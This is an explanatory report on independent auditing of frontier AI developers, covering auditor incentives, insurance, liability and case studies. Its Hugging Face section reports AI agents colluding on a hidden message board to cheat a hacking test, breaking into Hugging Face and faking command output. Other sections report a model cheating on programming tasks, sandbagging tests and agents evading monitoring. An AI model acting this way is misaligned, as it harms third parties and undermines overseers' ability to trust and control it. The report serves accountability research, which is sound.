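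The effect on pollution may be the hardest part to reproduce, because it depended on a regulator that could shut a plant down. An Illinois auditor's honest report could lead to a fine of $1 million, which a large developer can easily afford. More honest audits would still inform customers and courts, but they might not change the developer's behaviour much.

The Gujarat audits were also worse than anything documented among today's AI evaluators. AI evaluations are more likely to have a narrow scope or soft wording, which are harder to detect than a made-up pollution reading. Nobody has measured how common these problems are, so the benefit of a similar reform is unknown. But assigning auditors and paying them centrally would remove their reason to be lenient, whatever form the leniency takes, and neither step depends on physical measurements like pollution readings.

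### Enron and the audit regulator

In financial auditing, companies still pay their own auditors, but a regulator now oversees the auditors. The energy company Enron hid debts in outside partnerships while its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The next year, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and most of its staff.

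Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that decides which firms may audit listed companies, and inspects, investigates and fines those firms. The act also restricted the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, although a committee of the board now makes the choice instead of the managers.

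Inspection seems to have improved audits. Some countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who were open to inspection with those who were not. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, he found that auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. But PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for at least part of its opinion. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the typical rate is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. Even so, serious faults remained after two decades of inspections, in a field with far more detailed standards than AI has.

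### Competition between licensed verifiers

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. The nonprofit Fathom turned a related proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball into model legislation based on IVOs, and the FRONTIER Act uses a version of this idea.

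Supporters think private specialists can keep up with AI better than legislators can. Fathom, which says it takes no money from corporations, praises the bill for leaving test methods out of the law and letting verifiers improve them. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects the market to attract former AI engineers, insurance veterans and staff of government institutes.

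Developers would choose the verifier, and *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay in AI Frontiers, calls this a key design flaw because a verifier's financial interest could conflict with strict standards. King replies that every verifier will have a track record to protect, and that no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is true, but a developer might not mind one known for being lenient. In Gujarat, competition for clients pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

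Competition may still give auditors some reason to be accurate. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. King also stresses that the Commerce Department could take away the licence of a biased or careless IVO. But Gujarat's regulator had a similar power over its auditors, and it achieved little until someone began repeating their measurements. The threat of losing a licence is useful only if the government regularly rechecks the auditors' work.

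Fathom also wants the bill changed to give the government more ways to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Without that change, even an honest IVO might have little effect.

### Making insurers check

The AI Frontiers essay favours requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approves a dangerous company risks its own money, so it has reason to inspect the company properly and charge more for greater risk. Suppose Tarn has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage that it would have to pay for. An insurer would expect to pay out an average of $10 million a year. If better security halved the risk, the insurer would save an average of $5 million a year and could offer Tarn part of that as a discount.

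Insurers can also pay for safety work that no single customer would fund. An essay from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of making a house fire-resistant, which also protects its neighbours. The homeowner gains from only part of that protection, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of it.

But insurers don't yet know how to judge the risk. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, explains that they can't see which models a customer runs or whether its claimed controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never became able to check customers' security well enough to improve it. CSIS is discussing businesses that use AI, but an insurer would need even more information to judge a frontier developer. It would probably have to hire auditors, so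 insurance is better seen as another way to choose and pay auditors than as a replacement for them.

An insurer also has no reason to worry about losses beyond what it can pay. If Tarn could cause $100 billion of damage and its insurer had only $10 billion, the insurer would undervalue every precaution by a factor of ten. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters itself and charge each developer according to its risk. Developers that used more than a certain amount of computation for training would have to participate. Trout concedes that this financial logic fails for risks to humanity's existence, because no government would be left to pay. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes an approach in which developers share liability for one another's catastrophes. They might then form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and would have a reason to watch their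 rivals. Rivals have plenty of expertise, but few developers would want to show their files to competitors.

Insurance also depends on liability law. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that under current US law, victims generally have to prove that a developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. If they could prove this in only one case in five, the insurer in the first example would expect to pay $2 million a year instead of $10 million, and halving the risk would save it only $1 million a year. A legislator who wants insurers to police AI therefore has to make developers liable for more of the harm they cause.

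### Assigned auditors and public money

The proposal closest to the Gujarat reform comes from the Federation of American Scientists. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Tech Policy Press published a similar plan for a pooled industry fund. In Europe, the think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support outside assessors with grants and competitions, which would help small auditors that can't afford to wait for their first client.

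The biggest weakness of the Federation's fee is that it would be voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. Congress could make the fee compulsory, or government buyers could refuse to buy from companies that don't take part. Brundage and colleagues already recommend including audit requirements in public purchasing.

Political pressure is a second worry. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and gives this as a reason to use private auditors under public supervision. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so an administration that disliked an audit might press it to send a friendlier auditor next time. Randomly assigning auditors from a published list would make this harder.

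### Governments that test models themselves

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fee, and it may know about threats that it can't share with a private auditor. AISI's network attacks and sandbagging games show that a public body can attract people capable of difficult work. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, signed voluntary agreements in May 2026 that give it access to several developers' models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

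Developers can withdraw from those agreements, and King notes that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate. CAISI's funding is also uncertain. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it until 2029. King still wants Congress to fund its technical work, but would leave licensing and enforcement to other officials.

Governments also have conflicts of interest. They buy AI for their armed forces and want their own companies to lead, so they may prefer not to publish bad news. In September 2026 a coalition of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to release the framework under which the government reviews new models, and objected to a confidential process (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Secrecy is reasonable for a question about pathogens but much harder to justify for the rules of the review. AISI's detailed reports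 on its network tests show that a government body can publish a lot without helping attackers.

Direct testing is also only one part of an audit, and an institute that audited whole companies would need many more staff. A government could use its institute to test the most dangerous capabilities and to recheck the work of private auditors, who would do the slower work of reviewing records and conducting interviews.

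### Should auditors pay for bad opinions?

Making auditors liable would expose them to lawsuits as well as the risk of losing a client. If Tarn's auditor approved a safety case without opening the red team's records, people harmed by the model could sue both the auditor and Tarn.

Unlimited liability would probably drive away the few auditors who exist. A small nonprofit can't pay for a catastrophe, so it might refuse the riskiest clients or write opinions too cautious to be useful. Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms instead of five, which makes it harder for regulators to threaten the rest. Losing a leading AI evaluator would do even more damage because the field is so small.

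Honest auditors will also sometimes miss things. In AISI's sandbagging game, competent people with good access wrongly cleared one of the two sandbagging models at each stage. A court that held auditors liable for every miss would partly be punishing bad luck. Holding them liable only for statements they knew were false, or for claiming work they hadn't done, would target misconduct without punishing honest mistakes.

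### Should a certificate protect the developer?

Some designs offer developers legal protection in return for certification. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Ball's version, in which a developer that voluntarily meets a licensed private body's standards can't be sued over its customers' misuse of the model. California's legislators considered similar protection in SB 813, according to the AI Frontiers essay. Connecticut chose weaker protection in 2026. It is starting a pilot with up to five IVOs, whose certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it.

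Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that Fathom proposes a "rebuttable presumption", under which a court would presume that a certified company had met a high standard of care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Injured people usually have to prove negligence anyway, so the certificate would add to an already heavy burden.

Legal protection gives companies a reason to join a voluntary scheme, and a clear standard lets a careful company know what the law expects. But complete immunity would be dangerous if developers could choose their own certifiers, because they could pick lenient ones. Complete immunity would also give insurers less reason to check the companies they cover. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

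A legal presumption in an audited developer's favor is safer than a liability shield if a victim can defeat it by showing that the developer misled its auditor or changed the product after the audit. The victim would need access to the audit report to show this. Where the law already requires an audit, as in Illinois, lawmakers don't need to reward developers for having one, and a court could treat the report as one piece of evidence.

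### Protecting uninvited researchers

If researchers work without Tarn's permission, nobody at the company can soften their conclusions. But Tarn's terms of service may forbid attempts to get round its safeguards, which is what red-teamers do, and the company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. Experts at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* called for legal protection for outside evaluators.

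A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who meet certain conditions. Developers reasonably fear that criminals would claim to be researchers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore protect only good-faith work that follows established practice, and want to avoid shielding anyone from liability for harm. The conditions could require a researcher to report a jailbreak to Tarn privately and wait before publishing so that the company has time to fix it. The conditions should not require Tarn's approval, because the company could then choose its own critics again.

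A law that protected researchers from lawsuits wouldn't help one whose account Tarn had closed. Developers would also have to promise not to ban people for protected research, and someone outside the company would need to hear appeals.

### Who audits the auditors?

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord relies on outside auditors but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence means. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to judge whether they work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she would gain from stricter rules on who can audit, but the accord does lack these definitions. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but a group that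 small couldn't inspect many audits.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a separate endorsement for each speciality, so a firm that is good at cybersecurity couldn't automatically audit tests on pathogens. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could revoke a firm's accreditation. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards. Many of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that do such audits, which gives them experience and an interest in the outcome.

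Accreditation mostly shows that a firm is capable of good work. The oversight body could check whether the firm does good work by repeating a random part of each audit, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took a little over six person-months, so repeating a fifth of a similar project might take a little over one person-month, plus the time to learn the company's systems. The second team would need the same access as the first. It should sometimes use different methods, because using the same ones could repeat the first team's mistakes. Shared methods would make the results easier to compare. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is one attempt to develop them, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union.

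Rules on financial ties are already in use, but they have gaps. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) complains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that on its checklist, evaluators need only state whether staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month or holds a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

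Bak-Coleman documents several links between evaluators and the companies they assess:

- METR's AEF-1 checklist for its Anthropic assessment recorded no simultaneous employment, despite the team member who had discussed a job there.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job.
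- A former OpenAI consultant on the risks of AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- Anthropic invested in April 2025 in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors.

The Goodfire case is unusual because the investor, Anthropic, competes with OpenAI, the company under review, so the pressure could be to judge OpenAI too harshly. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but wouldn't prohibit the arrangement. Nobody has shown that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

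Bak-Coleman concludes that the evaluators are captured. The links give them reasons to be lenient or biased, but do not show that any finding changed as a result. Readers still need to know about the links.

Brundage and colleagues want compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, and would apply their cooling-off periods to moves in both directions between developers and auditors. A long ban would exclude many of the people who best understand how a frontier company works, because they have often worked at one. When American heart specialists write medical guidelines, an expert with ties to a company that makes a relevant or competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected. A similar compromise would let a former OpenAI engineer explain OpenAI's systems to an audit team without helping to write its conclusions.

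Disclosure rules cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing access, but that fear is weaker at an organisation with other work to do. In a comment on *Notes on Axes of Variation in Third Party Risk Assessment*, a member of Redwood Research writes that being shut out by developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". An oversight body could look for such organisations when choosing who repeats an audit, and the law could guarantee them access so that they don't need a developer's invitation.

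## What have outside audits found, and what changed as a result?

Better rules for auditors matter only if audits change what companies do. There are few cases so far in frontier AI, and the most detailed one is about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. OpenAI later let three outsiders study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's account. The outside analysis was 91 pages and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

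The team was two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to METR's opening summary, reprinted by beSpacific (2026). The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. Greenblatt (2026) writes that they received about 1,300 agent transcripts with the raw reasoning, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, and talked to staff. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the computing for the analysis. By METR's estimate, that computing was worth roughly $400,000, or about $300 per transcript.

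The auditors found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test was scored. They had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if it could see their method. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

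Some of the evidence was false, because agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The fakes the team saw were crude experiments and easy to notice, and the team found no sign that agents had altered the original records for that week. An auditor who relies on logs should still find out whether the system under investigation could have changed them.

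Explaining the behaviour was much harder, because the investigators couldn't query the internal model responsible for most of it. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could read what the model had done, but couldn't test whether changing one detail of the situation would change its behaviour.

METR's three-person team had six days to review 1,300 long transcripts, so it relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken a small part in the attack. In one result quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an AI analyst described an agent's malicious and deceptive action without making clear that it was either. A second AI analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. A human had to notice the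 mistake, though METR had no specific evidence that either analyst had misled it on purpose.

The agreement with OpenAI also excluded some of the most important questions. The team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. The scope also left out the agents' use of such message boards during training, which OpenAI says began in May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which it says continued after 13 July.

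One commenter on LessWrong argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite METR back. The commenter wanted METR to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. That answers part of the complaint, but not the part about future invitations. Even so, the public learned things from METR that it would not have learned from OpenAI. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI's report contains almost none of the models' own words.

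### What followed the break-in

Much of the reaction came before METR published. OpenAI had announced the previous week that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that fifteen states had demanded answers from the company. On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena, described in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

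The published report therefore can't have caused any of these steps. OpenAI may have heard some findings privately, and Greenblatt writes that the investigation partly informed the company's own report. But the incident would have put OpenAI under heavy pressure even if no outsider had investigated it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. METR's report is of limited use in supporting that allegation, because the team had agreed not to assess the safeguards. A court can order OpenAI to produce documents and make its employees testify, which METR could not do, so the lawsuit could reveal more than the audit did, though probably much later.

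METR had asked for a more thorough investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. Investigators would try to find out what motives drove a model's misbehaviour and how training had produced them. The August investigation made real progress in identifying the motives but could not trace their origin.

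### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has given METR several chances to criticise its risk reports. The terms have changed as METR's access has grown.

| Review published | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | Details in one minor criticism |
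| May 2026, on automated research | A private supplement, the staff survey's questions and earlier material | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| October 2026, on misalignment | Only the internal version of the risk report | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, on the pace of research | Eleven weeks of work with staff and internal data | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

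METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed about how well Anthropic had supported that conclusion. Anthropic thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the company's tests. METR was uncertain, partly because the model might have recognised the tests, and partly because Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour that others found. On one set of long programming tasks, METR had seen the model cheat in more than 10 per cent of runs.

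Private access helped METR judge how reliable Anthropic's tests were. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on secretly completing side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than the published score suggested. Readers of the public report would have had little reason to suspect either. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

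METR's second major disagreement was about the evidence that the model lacked dangerous abilities. That evidence came mainly from a small staff survey, which METR discussed again in *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 1 per cent.

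Five of the 16 participants didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and four then put the chance below 50 per cent. The fifth never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had received only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on the worrying answers can bias a survey, because the people who chose the reassuring answer get no chance to change their minds.

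METR (2026) writes in its summary of the May review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the company's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the absence of reports that the public model was automating research. In March, it had also counted weeks of use without a major incident in the model's favour. Evidence from public use is reasonable for a model already on sale, but it can't help anyone decide whether to release the next one.

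These reviews led to changes in what Anthropic wrote. In March, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones after seeing a revised draft of the sabotage report. One of the significant criticisms was that Anthropic should specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in a testable form. In May, METR expected the company to correct its account of the survey. Clearer claims make the next audit easier, but neither review describes a resulting change to a model or its safeguards.

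In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had stronger models by then, so the change may have had nothing to do with METR's criticism. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review of the new assessment as relatively lightweight.

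In November, METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether the July models had crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. Their disagreement is more useful than a general complaint about weak evidence because readers can ask Anthropic what it would have done differently if it had accepted METR's view.

METR's access had improved greatly since March, and METR no longer reported a general veto, which it had said it wanted removed. But outsiders could check less of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted so much. Redactions alone don't show that a company has become less open, since an auditor who learns more of its research secrets will have more to leave out.

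### Parts that no one reviewed

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report covered misalignment and automated research, but not the section on chemical and biological weapons. That section contains what The Next Web considers the report's most serious disclosure, that over eleven months Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors without the filters meant to block help with such weapons. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, could have requested an outside review of the whole report but had not done so.

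Comparing several companies can show whether a problem is common. METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without permission. It covered the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and The Decoder reports that it documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies. OpenAI's agents began using message boards in training in May, about two months after that period ended, so an assessment of those four weeks could not have reported it.

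After METR and Redwood spent three weeks inside OpenAI, the company repaired its agent-monitoring system. This is the best example of an outside assessment of a frontier developer leading to a technical change, although METR hasn't verified the repairs. OpenAI probably acted because the faults were specific and it had its own reasons to fix them.

The White House accord has not yet produced any audits to compare. Stan reports that, besides hiring auditors, the six companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January.

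### What public documents can show

Outsiders can examine many more companies if they use only published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises decisions about them, with equal weight for each of the four areas. A score of 0 meant the framework didn't mention a practice, and 100 meant it met the highest standard. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

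Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI second with 33 and Cohere lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the low scores weren't only due to an unrealistic standard. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

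The order of the top companies is less informative than the gaps. Moving a criterion of average weight from "partially addressed" (25 per cent) to "moderately addressed" (50 per cent) changes a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would have put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, and reasonable people could disagree about that many scores. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

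The assessment could not establish whether companies kept their promises, or whether the promised processes were any good. It cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite a commitment in its framework to share test results. The method also penalises phrases such as "may consider", so a careful company with a vague framework could score worse than a careless company with a well-drafted one. This is fair for finding out what outsiders can hold a company to, but the scores don't measure how safe the company is.

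Other graders get different results because they count different things. Stelling and colleagues and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent, but Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21, whereas AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave it 5. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute also grades companies on broader conduct and sends them a survey. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) described outside reviews of frontier risks as "far from independent". Anthropic again got the highest overall grade in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

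Outsiders can sometimes also check a company's reasoning using public documents. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* agreed with Anthropic that its model Mythos 5.1 probably fell below one of the company's thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The reviewers warned that the same level of testing would probably be too shallow for more powerful models and urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments.

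It's too early to say whether scoring the frameworks has led to any improvement. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since revised their frameworks, but without a second round of scoring it's unclear whether the revisions meet more of the criteria. The scores from SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, aren't comparable with the later ones because that edition considered all of a company's public documents.

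### New York City's hiring law

Other kinds of software have been audited for longer. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest. If a tool selected 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio for women would be 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish that result and keep using the tool.

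In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer whose tool selects some groups much less often than others has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. Fines start at $500, while publishing the audit results could help someone sue the employer for discrimination.

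The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency in charge had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Operators at the city's helpline also misdirected three quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made about such tools.

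### Europe's platform audits

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits, and the platforms published the reports in late 2024. These auditors had far more access than Wright and colleagues had, and they had to give an opinion on whether a platform had complied with each of its legal duties.

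Some duties are easy to check, such as keeping a public archive of a platform's advertisements, but others are vague. Platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to elections or to children, but the law contains no measure of effectiveness. Auditors often relied on the platform's own definitions, and some gave no opinion on matters the European Commission was already investigating. A favourable opinion on a vague duty may therefore mostly show that the platform followed its own interpretation.

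A platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't, so the audits produce plans for improvement. Penalties have come from Commission investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million over its paid verification marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, before the first audits were finished.

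### Did the face-analysis companies improve?

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 face-analysis audit by Buolamwini and Gebru, had no legal force and no inside access. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six countries to test how often commercial products misidentified a person's gender. Buolamwini and Gebru named the three companies and sent them the results before publication. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit hadn't named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

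| Company | Named in the first audit | 2017 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | – | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | – | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. In 2018, Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still made about as many errors as the named companies had made a year earlier. If the whole industry had been improving, Amazon and Kairos would probably have done better.

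This is good evidence that the audit made a difference, but it has weaknesses. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their error rates might have fallen too, from an even higher level. Two companies are also a very small comparison group, and the researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name. The improvement was measured on a single task with a known set of photographs, so it doesn't show that the products became safe for police use, or that they improved at anything the audit hadn't measured.

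### What came before real change

| Case | Publicity | Criterion | Access | Penalty | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | High | Clear error rate | Public product | None | Large falls in error |
| New York City hiring law | Low | Clear ratio, no pass mark | Employer's data | Small, rarely imposed | Few published audits |
| European platform audits | Moderate | Often vague | Wide | Large, but imposed by the Commission | Improvement plans |
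| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Moderate | Company's own claims | Growing | None | Revised reports |
| OpenAI's agent monitoring | Low | Can an agent evade it? | Three weeks inside | None | Repairs, according to OpenAI |
| Hugging Face investigation | Very high | None set | Six days, one week's data | Possible, through the courts | Slower development, announced before publication |

A clear criterion seems to matter most in these cases, provided someone has a reason to act on the result. The face-analysis companies and OpenAI could tell exactly what was wrong and whether they had fixed it. New York's law also set a clear measure, but an employer could usually avoid publishing the result, and a bad result had no legal consequence.

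Deep access helped auditors find faults that outsiders would have missed, but it didn't guarantee that a company would correct them. When there is no penalty for leaving faults uncorrected, publicity can still put pressure on a company if its customers care about the audit's result and can switch to a competitor. Frontier AI companies also compete for customers, but few customers will leave because a model might have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

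All of these cases are weak evidence. Any two of them differed in several ways, and the companies that invite auditors in may be the ones most willing to change anyway. Only the Gender Shades follow-up had a comparison group, and it was a rough one. The Gujarat experiment, which randomly assigned plants to audit rules, is much stronger evidence, but it involved factories that a regulator could close.

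It will be hard to tell from the coming Illinois audits whether auditing changes what companies do, because the duty begins on the same day for every large developer, leaving no similar unaudited companies for comparison. Lawmakers could get better evidence by staggering the start dates. A simpler option would be to require each auditor to list its earlier findings and check which ones the company had fixed.
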